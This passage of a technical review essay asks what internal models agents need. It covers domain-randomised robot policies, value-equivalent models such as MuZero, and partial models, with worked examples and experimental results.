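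An average also gives little assurance about rare cases. Nayebi proves a version of the memory bound for each block of related tests, where the limit is the overall limit divided by the block's share of the tests. With a regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, the overall limit of 6% becomes 60% for a block that makes up a tenth of the tests. For a block that makes up less than 6%, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. If few tests concern fire alarms, for example, the robot's memory may contain nothing useful about them.

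Low average regret shows competence across a chosen distribution of histories and tests, which amounts to robustness only if that distribution covers a wide range of conditions. Structural stability is a much stricter kind of robustness, because one controller has to succeed after every small change to the plant.

### Tests that already ask for predictions

The conclusion depends even more on the choice of tests. Every bet is on which observations will follow certain actions, so an agent that wins these bets can make predictions almost by definition. The wrong-bet inequality mostly converts a statement about scores into one about errors. Nayebi accepts this dependence, writing that "Necessity is task-relative" and that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

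Meng and colleagues give an example of how little an agent may need to know to pursue a large family of goals. Suppose that a robot can give a box one of two shoves and wants the box to stop near a goal point, which may be anywhere on the floor. It tries to minimize the average squared distance between the goal and where the box stops. There are infinitely many goals, but the robot can choose the better shove for any of them from three numbers. Two give the difference between the two shoves' average stopping points, and the third gives the difference between their average squared distances from a fixed origin. The robot doesn't need to estimate the box's hidden state or the probability of any particular outcome.

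Most robots also have no way to report "yes" or "no". Nayebi argues that adding a report loses no generality, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts. But ordinary tasks may not require such a commitment. A robot that tries the drawer and fetches the key only if the drawer stays shut never bets on whether the drawer is locked. It uses feedback instead of prediction, as a high-gain controller does. It has to bet only if it must decide whether to fetch the key before trying the drawer, for instance because the key is in another building. Applying the theorem to a real robot would require finding such decisions in its normal work and showing that they cover a wide range of tests.

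The memory theorem is less open to the charge of circularity. It requires only that two histories call for opposite choices and that a wrong choice lowers performance, as in many ordinary tasks. Its premise is about performance and its conclusion is about the agent's internal state, so researchers could test the theorem in a recurrent network by comparing the network's state after the two histories.

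Some evidence suggests that trained agents reveal a model even when their goals don't meet the theorems' requirements. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's dynamics from model-free agents' Q-values, their estimates of the future reward from each action. The method worked well in several environments with goal sets that clearly violated the paper's theoretical conditions. But it doesn't cover partial observability, and Nayebi offers no experiment for that case.

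### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for Nayebi's theorems under partial observability.

1. *What varies?* The history and the test, each with a fixed distribution. The distributions may mix several regimes of the environment.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* It gets a full description of each test, but it has to infer the hidden state and the regime from its history.
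3. *How much error still counts as success?* A small average regret, relative to the best bet that the history allows. Performance on individual tests may be very poor.
4. *What must the model describe?* Which of the tested outcomes are likelier than not and, if the bets use several thresholds, their approximate probabilities. It need not describe the hidden states.
5. *Where does the model sit?* The predictions are in the map from histories and bets to answers. The memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite confident bets, but a plain record of the past is enough.

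## Robot policies trained across randomised simulators

The theorems about agents assume good performance, and most of them don't show that training produces agents that perform well enough. Robotics provides some evidence, because engineers routinely train one policy to control many different machines without an input that identifies the machine.

Engineers train robot policies across randomised simulators because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy trained in only one may fail outside it. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new masses, frictions, delays and sizes, usually at the start of each training episode. The policy doesn't receive these values. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes this as a way to stop the learner overfitting to individual simulations. Let ξ be the values drawn, and let J(π; ξ) be the expected total reward of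 policy π in the world they define. Training searches for the policy that maximises the average of J(π; ξ) over the chosen distribution of ξ.

As in structural stability, one controller has to work on many plants without being told which one it has. But the range of plants is much wider, and the policy only has to do well on average. If one simulated robot in 100 has its motors wired backwards, a policy that fails on all of those can still succeed 99% of the time. *Physical AI* makes the related point that a range that includes the real robot's parameter values is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near them. How often the values change also matters. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), domain randomisation typically draws new values for every episode, whereas its predecessors in robust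 control fixed a sample of plants at the start.

### When one response is good enough

A one-line system shows when this kind of variation requires a policy to learn anything about its plant. Let x be the distance from a target and u the push that the policy gives, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t).

The number b sets how the system responds to a push u. It changes between episodes, and the policy isn't given its value. With a fixed gain k, the rule u = −kx turns an error x into (1 − bk)x at each step, so the error shrinks only if 1 − bk lies between −1 and 1.

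If b can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, a gain of 1 at least halves the error at every step, so the policy doesn't need to estimate b.

Now suppose that b is either +1 or −1. The error is multiplied by 1 − k when b is +1 and by 1 + k when b is −1. A positive k makes the error grow when b is −1, a negative k makes it grow when b is +1, and k = 0 leaves it unchanged. No fixed gain works for both values, but a policy with memory can push once and observe the result. If x starts at 1 and a push of −1 takes it to 0, then b is +1. If the push takes x to 2, then b is −1, and a push of +2 brings x to 0. The policy has to remember one bit because the two cases need opposite actions, as we would expect from Nayebi's memory theorem.

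Even here, a policy can reach the target without working out the sign of b, by using a gain of 1 on odd steps and −1 on even steps. If b is +1, the first step brings x to zero. If b is −1, the first step doubles x and the second brings it to zero. This rule needs a clock but stores nothing about b.

When disturbances continue, uncertainty about the sign increases the error. Suppose a random disturbance with a mean square of 1 hits the system at every step. A policy matched to the correct sign can keep the mean squared error at 1. The alternating rule pushes the wrong way at every other step, which raises the mean squared error to 3. Uncertainty over the milder range of b increases the error less. With a gain of 1, the mean squared error is 1.33 when b is 0.5 or 1.5, and no other fixed gain gives a lower error at both values.

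Variation therefore forces a policy to identify something only when no single response is good enough for all cases. Whether a response is good enough depends on the tolerance.

### A robot arm that pushes a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. Their main policy was recurrent, meaning it had an internal memory that it updated at every step.

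In engineering, *system identification* means working out a system's properties from its responses. Peng and colleagues reasoned that a recurrent policy could learn to do this implicitly, without anyone choosing which properties to estimate, because the history of states and actions shows how the arm and puck respond. They compared it with policies without recurrent memory.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
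|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Memoryless, but given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly mattered. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12, and chance could produce that gap. The memoryless policy succeeded in most trials, so much of this task seems to resemble the case where b lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The policy can see where the puck has gone and push it again.

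Peng and colleagues also retrained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The noise was new at every step, so the policy could only learn to tolerate it. At least part of the benefit of randomisation therefore came from robustness rather than identification.

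### What a robot hand's memory contained

We can't tell what a policy's memory holds from its success rate. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI examined the memory directly in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Ordinary software worked out the moves, and a recurrent policy controlled the fingers. The researchers began training in a single simulated environment and widened the ranges of the simulator's randomised parameters as the policy improved. The best policy fully scrambled a real cube, a task as hard as solving one, in 2 of 10 trials.

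The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube up to 50 times. The average time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4 as a trial went on. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flips were slower again, although the hand rarely dropped the cube. When they kept the memory but redrew the physical parameters, the hand failed more often than when they erased the memory.

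They suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old dynamics. That would be good evidence that the policy uses its memory. But part of the rise could occur because a hand that has already managed ten flips is probably in one of the easier environments, so a newly drawn one is likely to be harder. The slowdown after the memory reset can't be explained this way, because the environment stayed the same.

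Akkaya and colleagues then trained *probes*, small models that predict some property from a network's internal state. The first probes predicted whether a property was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, they did little better than guessing. After a few seconds, they were right about the cube's size more than 80% of the time but about its mass only 50–60% of the time. Another probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal ranges. Its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, which is roughly equivalent to ruling out half of the possible sizes. A better probe might find more information in the same internal state.

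The researchers think that mass matters less than size for turning a face of the cube. A policy trained to reorient a plain block did so by tossing it around, and it stored more information about mass. This fits the one-line example, where a policy has to learn about a parameter only if the parameter changes what it should do.

Policies trained with wider randomisation also had more informative memories. Across four versions of the block policy, the accuracy of the cube-size probe rose from 68% with the narrowest randomisation to 83% with the widest. We would expect this from a selection theorem about variation, but the versions with wider randomisation had also trained for longer.

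### Eight numbers for a walking robot

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built identification into a four-legged robot in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). In simulation, one network compresses 17 properties, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with these numbers as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement, and the real robot uses this estimate in their place.

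The designers built this mechanism in, so its presence can't show that training forces identification. The experiment does show how much identification helps. The success rates below come from simulated tests with changing conditions.

| What the policy had to go on | Success |
|---|---|
| The true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| The estimated eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Nothing, but trained from the start to be robust | 62.4% |
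| Estimates of the original 17 properties | 56.5% |
| The first policy, with the estimation module turned off | 52.1% |

The policy uses the estimate, since turning the module off lowers the success rate by 21 percentage points. With a single robust response, the robot still succeeds in 62% of trials, so it would not need to identify anything if a 60% success rate were good enough.

Estimating all 17 properties did worse than estimating none. Kumar and colleagues point out that some properties can vary together with identical effects on what the robot observes, so it can't separate them. It also doesn't need to, because, they write, the eight numbers don't have to be correct in any "ground truth" sense as long as they lead to the right action. When the robot began to slip on an oily sheet, two of the numbers changed, and they stayed changed after it recovered its gait, because the floor was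 still slippery.

### Comparison with an ideal memory

Nobody knows what the ideal memory for a walking robot would contain. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses tasks simple enough to have known optimal solutions. Ten are prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin. Four are bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode has a new hidden bias or payout, much as domain randomisation gives a robot new masses.

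The best possible agent, called Bayes-optimal, starts from the correct probabilities and updates them with each observation. For the coin, it needs to remember only the counts of heads and tails. Trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like this agent.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the network and the ideal agent. They trained a map from the network's states to the ideal agent's, and found that the ideal agent, placed in the mapped state, nearly always gave the same output as the network. The reverse map was often less accurate, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, its state may differ after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the counts are the same. Mikulik and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards a minimal memory. This supports the doubt about the theorems of Wentworth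 and Nayebi that assume one.

On some measures in this experiment, untrained networks matched the ideal agent's states about as well as trained ones did. A large random network keeps some trace of almost everything it has observed, so a probe may find a property in its memory that training did not put there. A probe's accuracy is stronger evidence that training produced the property when a probe of the untrained network does worse.

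### Useful combinations of properties

More recent work on quadrotors (drones with four propellers) helps show what trained policies encode. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 specialist policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. This network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg.

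The network was never trained to estimate physical properties, but a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the memory's values, recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, where 1 is perfect. Eschmann and colleagues explain that the policy has to infer only what affects the quadrotor's response, such as this ratio, which can be the same for a heavy quadrotor with strong motors and a light one with weak motors.

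The training method probably made identification more necessary. Specialists for different quadrotors respond differently to the same situation, so the network can't imitate them well without identifying the kind of quadrotor it is flying. A policy trained only on reward could learn a compromise between those responses. Training covered ratios only up to 5, and on a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of about 12, the policy stayed in control but made substantial errors in height.

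In *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) studied a quadrotor policy that summarises its recent history in eight numbers, as Kumar and colleagues' robot does. They tried to recover 19 physical properties from those numbers using two decoders. One gave a single best guess, and the other sampled from a range of possible quadrotors. To test each decoder, they built a standard controller from the decoded properties and compared its motor commands with the policy's on recorded flights.

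On the fastest flight, the commands correlated at 0.72 for the sampling decoder and 0.08 for the single guess. After the researchers attached an off-centre weight to a hovering quadrotor, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.61. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the eight numbers identify a class of quadrotors that behave alike. A single best guess tends towards an average of the class, which may not behave like any quadrotor in it. But their training also rewarded the network for making the physical properties recoverable, so the eight numbers may hold more information about those properties than control alone would require.

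A similar qualification applies to *SleepWalking* (2026), which covers legged robots that walk without cameras. Training used terrain information that the finished policy doesn't receive. In a layer close to the output of a humanoid robot's policy, linear probes recovered the surrounding terrain heights with an R² of 0.54 and the policy's own reconstruction of those heights with an R² of 0.92. The policy thus carries its estimate of the ground, including the errors, almost all the way to its actions.

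### Caution in place of adaptation

Varying the simulator doesn't always produce a policy that adapts. Eschmann and colleagues explain that a memoryless policy tends to become conservative because, in situations that are dangerous for the weakest quadrotors in the training set, it has to take the action that saves them, even when the quadrotor it is flying could safely do something better. Kumar and colleagues saw this kind of caution on their real robot. With the estimation module off and a load of more than 8 kg, it rarely fell, but it also failed to walk forward.

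*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) also finds that more randomisation makes a racing policy more robust but limits its performance. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes policies trained this way as overly conservative when the dynamics or rewards vary widely. *Physical AI* adds that very broad randomisation ranges can make a policy cautious without fixing its failures on the real robot.

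Caution may still be worthwhile. In *GzDRL* (2026), a quadrotor had to balance an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with this variation received slightly less reward during training than one trained with fixed dynamics (398 against 428), but far more on 1,000 test episodes with varied dynamics (643 against 440).

Some memoryless policies also transfer well. Eschmann and colleagues cite an earlier memoryless racing policy that flew two real quadrotors with thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11. That policy can't have inferred the ratio from past responses, so one set of reactions must have been good enough for both. Success across varied plants therefore doesn't always require identifying the plant.

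In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) bound how far a policy trained by domain randomisation falls short of the best policy for the real world. Their theory highlights the importance of policies that use their history. But a policy with a memory may still not learn to use it well. *Poke and Strike* (2025) reports that recurrent training alone was not enough for tasks in which a robot must first discover an object's properties through deliberate exploratory movements. Similarly, in the one-line example, a policy that never pushes will never find out the sign of b.

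### A few parameters and a predictive model

Most of these probes recover parameters, which are much less than a world model because they yield predictions only when combined with the system's equation. Suppose a policy for the one-line system encodes the value b = −1. An engineer who knows the equation x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) can use that value to predict the result of any push. The policy may contain only a rule such as "if b is −1, push in the direction of the error", which doesn't predict what the push will do.

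Zhang and colleagues fed the decoded properties into a simulator and predicted how far wind-like forces would push the quadrotor off course. The predictions were good for sideways errors and worse for vertical ones. But they took only the eight numbers from the policy and relied on the simulator for the laws of motion. They say that such numbers are not physical models that anyone can run forward in time.

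*PRISM* (2026) comes closer to testing for prediction. Its probes test whether features of a humanoid robot's upcoming response can be read from the policy, though none of these features was an input or a training target. *PRISM* also notes that a probe may read a quantity that the policy doesn't use to choose its actions. Even a perfect readout of the robot's ordinary motion would cover only the actions the policy takes, whereas a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues must also cover the actions it doesn't take.

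*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examines how the memory changes over time instead of what it contains. In fully trained recurrent policies, the memory consistently settled into cycles while the policy interacted with its environment. These cycles resemble the oscillator that a linear regulator needs for a periodic signal. But the environment drives the memory at every step, as the ground drives Thobani's bicycle spring. Showing that a network contains an oscillator would require cutting off its observations, or holding them constant, and checking whether the cycle continued.

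To test directly whether a policy uses its stored estimate, researchers could replace that estimate with one for a heavier robot and check whether the policy's actions changed to match. Kumar and colleagues' ablation and the memory resets on the robot hand are cruder tests of this kind. They show that the policies depend on what they store, but not that they use it to predict. The evidence so far suggests only that training across varied simulators can lead a policy to identify the few combinations of properties that change what it should do, especially if it has a memory and if a single cautious strategy for all the simulators would perform much worse.

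### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for policies trained by domain randomisation.

1. *What varies?* The plant's physical parameters, over ranges that the designer chooses. They usually stay fixed within an episode, but some designs also change them during it.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* No. The policy has only its observations and, if it has a memory, its history.
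3. *How much error still counts as success?* A good deal. Training maximises average reward, and a policy may fail completely on rare plants.
4. *What must the model describe?* Nothing, if one response is good enough for every plant. Otherwise the policy usually has to identify whichever combinations of parameters change the best action.
5. *Where does the model sit?* In recurrent policies, probes find the estimates in the memory. In Kumar and colleagues' design, they sit in eight numbers that a separate network passes to the policy.

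## Planning agents whose models predict only value

Researchers had to look inside robot policies to find out what the policies had learned about their plants. Other agents contain a model because engineers gave them one, along with a planner that uses it to compare possible actions. With these agents, we can ask how much the model can leave out before decisions get worse. The answer limits what selection theorems can prove, because if a small model is enough for perfect performance, no theorem that assumes only good performance can show that a system must contain a larger one.

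### Models that give the same updates

A planner usually compares policies by their value. The value v_π(s) is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π, with each step's delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ. To compute it, the planner can start from any guess v and repeatedly replace it with

T_π v(s) = expected value of [reward + γ v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The guesses converge to v_π, and the planner needs a model only to compute these updates.

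*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as value equivalent to the environment if it gives the correct Bellman update T_π v for every policy π in a chosen set Π and every function v in a chosen set V. A planner that uses only policies in Π and functions in V does as well with this model as with a perfect one.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free transition parameters. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, and Π includes, for each action, a policy that always takes it. If V contains 10 linearly independent functions, at most 1,000 parameters remain free. If it contains 20, only the true model is adequate. But if Π contains only one policy, which always takes the same action, 1,520 parameters remain free even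 when V contains every function, because the updates never involve the other four actions.

A model with limited capacity is more useful for planning when it has to predict less. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict every transition, using a four-room grid world and a simple catching game. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be very simple.

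The 2020 definition still requires more than a planner needs, because most functions in a large V aren't the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when Π contains every policy, many models can meet this requirement, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the environment.

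The guarantee holds if Π contains every deterministic policy, but fails if even one is missing. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner may then choose a suboptimal policy.

An adequate model can get individual moves wrong. When Grimm and colleagues followed the best policy through one such model of the four rooms, the path included diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors balance out, so the model still gives every policy its correct value.

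### A drawer and an irrelevant lamp

Suppose a robot can pull or push a drawer. Pulling opens a closed drawer half the time and leaves an open drawer open. Pushing always leaves the drawer closed. A nearby lamp turns green or red at random at every step, whatever the robot does. The robot scores 1 for each step that ends with the drawer open, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

This environment has four states and 24 free transition parameters. A model that leaves out the lamp has two states, "closed" and "open", and four parameters. If the robot always pulls, an open drawer is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value v of a closed drawer satisfies

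v = ½ (1 + 0.9 × 10) + ½ × 0.9v,

which gives 9.09. The table shows all four deterministic policies that ignore the lamp.

| Action when closed | Action when open | Value when closed | Value when open |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull | pull | 9.09 | 10 |
| pull | push | 3.45 | 3.10 |
| push | pull | 0 | 10 |
| push | push | 0 | 0 |

The values are the same in the real environment, whichever colour the lamp shows, so the two-state model ranks these policies correctly. Its best policy, always pulling, is also the best in the real environment, because watching the lamp can't improve the score.

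The 2020 definition with all functions would rule this model out. Take the function that equals 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. Its correct update depends on the probability of a green lamp, so the model would have to include that probability. But this function isn't the value of any policy in the table. Grimm and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that if the values of the chosen policies don't depend on some variable, a properly value-equivalent model can give that variable any behaviour at all. (A policy that pulled only on green would have values that depend on the lamp, so Π must exclude it here.)

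Under a different reward, the robot scores 1 if it leaves the drawer open after seeing a green lamp, or closed after seeing a red one. A policy that ignores the lamp scores on half of all steps, so it is worth 5. Pulling and pushing therefore look equally good in both states of the two-state model. A policy that pulls on green and pushes on red is worth much more, about 8.5 with the drawer open and 8.2 with it closed, averaged over the lamp's colour.

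Changing the reward numbers cannot fix the two-state model, because its states do not record the colour. With the full model, the robot would need only the new reward to plan again.

### What MuZero's model predicts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an early and influential system of this kind built at DeepMind. MuZero has three networks. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy (a probability for each action). Before each move, a tree search uses these networks to explore possible sequences of actions.

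The researchers trained the model by running it five steps ahead along recorded sequences of actions and penalising errors in its predictions of the reward, the value, and the policy that the search had produced at each step. They didn't require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. The agent was free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

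MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best previous agent, which had no built-in model, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. With ten seconds per move in Go, MuZero still matched a search that used a perfect model, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second per move. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulated sequences did not improve play.

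In 2021, Grimm and colleagues connected MuZero to their theory by showing that a simplified version of its training loss limits the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the agent's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. When they also trained the model on the values of the agent's past policies, the agent's median Atari score improved.

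### When MuZero's model meets unfamiliar policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies other than the agent's own. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

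For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were almost exact one or two steps ahead and less accurate further ahead. Errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training predicted inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model predicts the wrong value for that policy.

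In MuZero, the learned policy directs the search towards promising actions. The researchers then tested how far the model could guide the search without this policy. They gave all actions equal probabilities and estimated values by playing out random actions in the model. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In another Cart Pole test, the learned policy kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model made smaller errors.

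MuZero's planner thus uses its model, but the model is reliable only near the agent's current behaviour. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, since it gives limited help in finding better ones. They tested only deterministic environments and MuZero's original training method. Later systems added other training signals. EfficientZero, for instance, also penalises errors in predicting the next hidden state, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

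Random environments cause another problem, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Suppose the robot in the first version of the drawer example pulls a closed drawer. The next state is worth 10 or 9.09 with equal probability, which averages 9.55. A correct random model samples one of these two values. Training compares the sample with the value of the actual next state, so the expected squared error includes the variance of the model's own samples, here about 0.21. A model that always predicts an invented state worth 9.55 has no such variance, so its expected error is lower than the correct model's.

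Voelcker and colleagues prove that this bias affects a family of training losses, including MuZero's, when the model is random. They remove it from model learning by subtracting an estimate of the variance. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values correctly one step ahead in a random environment, which supports MuZero's use of one, though random models did better in some of their experiments.

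### Models of the actions that matter

More recent theorems apply the same idea to agents without a built-in model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a partial version of the theorem about general agents. An affordance is a state-action pair in which the action reliably has its intended result. For example, a gripper can pick up a block next to it, but not one across the room.

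Their premise concerns a deterministic agent and tasks made of up to n steps. The agent's probability of success may fall short of the best possible by more than ζ on a given task only with probability less than δ. An observer can then recover the transition probabilities for the afforded pairs from the agent's policy. The typical error is

φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ),

and the probability of a much larger error falls exponentially. For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is about 0.055, and the error exceeds 0.105 with a probability of at most about 0.04%.

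The theorem guarantees nothing about actions outside the afforded set. It also assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. That seems doubtful, because a robot that misjudges one drawer will probably fail at many tasks that involve it.

A partial model can also make planning much faster. If a task has only one solution, a sequence of 5 actions chosen from 100, a blind search needs about 10 billion tries on average. If the solution's actions are all among 10 afforded ones, a search restricted to those 10 needs about 100,000. But if the partial model omits a necessary action, the restricted search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the other actions a small probability. Their method adjusts this probability automatically, and for sequences of 5 actions it needs at most about 35 times as many tries as it would with the best probability for each task.

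In their experiments, a language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, searches restricted to actions the model judged possible led to a solution in five steps on average. Searches over all actions found no reward within their budget of four simulations. With seven blocks, the restricted searches led to an average score of 0.21 when the robot acted, compared with −0.84 for the unrestricted searches. These are averages over only four runs, and the researchers imposed the restriction themselves, through prompts.

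Restricting the agent's behaviour can shrink a model from infinite to finite size. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe a hidden coin that an agent can toss again or leave alone. After each action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of the coin. If it could leave the coin alone any number of times in a row, the readings could lead to infinitely many degrees of belief, and a full model would need a state for each. If the agent always tosses again after leaving the coin alone once or twice, it gets at most three readings per toss. A model of the interactions that actually occur then needs only finitely many states, but it can't predict what an agent would learn by leaving the coin alone for longer.

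### More rewards require a fuller model

Each additional reward gives the agent another value function to get right. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* uses this to work out when values determine the true model. For each state and action, every goal gives one equation:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [reward in s′ + γ × value of s′].

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s. With 20 states, there are 20 unknown probabilities for each pair of state and action, so 20 suitably different goals determine them. In a deterministic environment, one goal is usually enough, because an observer only has to find the next state whose value fits. One goal isn't enough if two candidate states have the same value, such as two squares of a maze at the same distance from the exit.

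In experiments with the four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the rules almost perfectly when movement was deterministic. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent, and 20 were enough when the agent sometimes teleported.

Training on a narrow set of rewards sometimes produces a model that can be reused for other kinds of goals. In Reacher, a simulated arm, the researchers trained an agent on four goals that concerned only position. They then recovered its implicit model and used it to train policies for reaching particular angular velocities. These policies worked almost perfectly, probably because the arm's velocity affects its later position, so the agent needed velocity to estimate value. The lamp in the first drawer example affects nothing that earns a reward, so similar training would give an agent no reason to learn about it.

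Designers have begun to choose explicitly what a model includes. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) defines a set of variables as sufficient for a task if, given those variables and the action, the rest of the state provides no further information about the reward. The set is minimal if removing any variable makes it insufficient. In the example, the drawer alone is sufficient for the first reward, but the second reward also requires the lamp.

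Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, divide the model's state so that the reward depends only on a set of named, symbolic variables. The agent can then adapt to a new reward without further experience, provided that the new reward also depends only on those variables. If the lamp's colour were one of them, the robot could switch to the second reward immediately. A designer still has to anticipate which variables future rewards will use. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier work on sufficient states, where the questions that must be answerable from a model are fixed in advance.

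### Partial models in control and in planning

The internal model principle also requires only a partial model, one that covers the exosystem but not the plant, because feedback compensates for what the model leaves out. A planner that compares actions before trying any of them has no such feedback, so its model must predict how those actions affect value.

A value-equivalent model can leave out the lamp because the lamp doesn't affect the reward, but a structurally stable regulator can't leave out an oscillating disturbance just because it doesn't currently reach the room. A small change to the plant might let the disturbance in, and the same controller would have to cancel it without being redesigned, so the controller needs the right oscillator in advance. This suggests that a theorem can show that a system must model things that don't yet matter only if it requires the system to succeed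 across changes in the environment or the reward.

### The case for fuller models

The narrower the range of tasks an agent must do well, the smaller and less reusable we can expect its model to be. At the extreme, a policy optimal for a single reward contains only a few dozen bits of information about a 20-state environment. *Physical AI* similarly warns that a state good enough for ranking one policy's actions may not be enough for pursuing a different objective. Such a model may also be of little help to a human overseer who asks about something that doesn't affect the reward.

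Models that predict more than value can serve more purposes. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) arranges designs along a spectrum from models that preserve observations to models that preserve only what a task needs, with MuZero near the task end. It notes that an agent with an exact belief about the hidden state can compute optimal values for any reward on that state if it also knows the environment's rules. Zhu argues that a generalist agent should learn reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, because learning a separate model for every task and environment would be impractical.

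Fuller models may also be easier to learn from little data. He and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that predicting observations could help a model generalise, since each observation contains more to learn from than a reward does. But fuller models use more capacity, and Schrittwieser and colleagues criticise models that must reproduce whole images for using most of theirs on detail that may not matter.

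*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By this standard, a small model is better when the designer knows which decisions the agent will face, and a fuller one is better otherwise. Even a generalist agent's model can leave out anything its likely tasks won't involve.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers are for value-equivalent models, with MuZero as the main example.

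1. *What varies?* The policies that the planner compares. The environment's rules and the reward stay fixed.
2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* There is no change in the environment to announce. The planner itself chooses which policies to consider.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* The definition allows no error in the chosen updates or values. MuZero's predictions have errors, which grow further ahead and for unfamiliar actions.
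4. *What must the model describe?* Whatever affects the values of the chosen policies. It may leave out or misdescribe everything else.
5. *Where does the model sit?* In networks that the designers built for the purpose, and the planner uses them at every move. In Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem, it is implicit in the policy.

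## Sequence models that perform well with inconsistent maps

Unlike MuZero, a sequence model has no built-in world model. It learns only to predict the next item, or token, in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next turn of a taxi ride. Researchers have tested whether a model that predicts almost perfectly must have learned the rules behind the sequences. They used a street map, a board game and planetary orbits because they know the rules of each exactly.

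### Taxi rides through Manhattan

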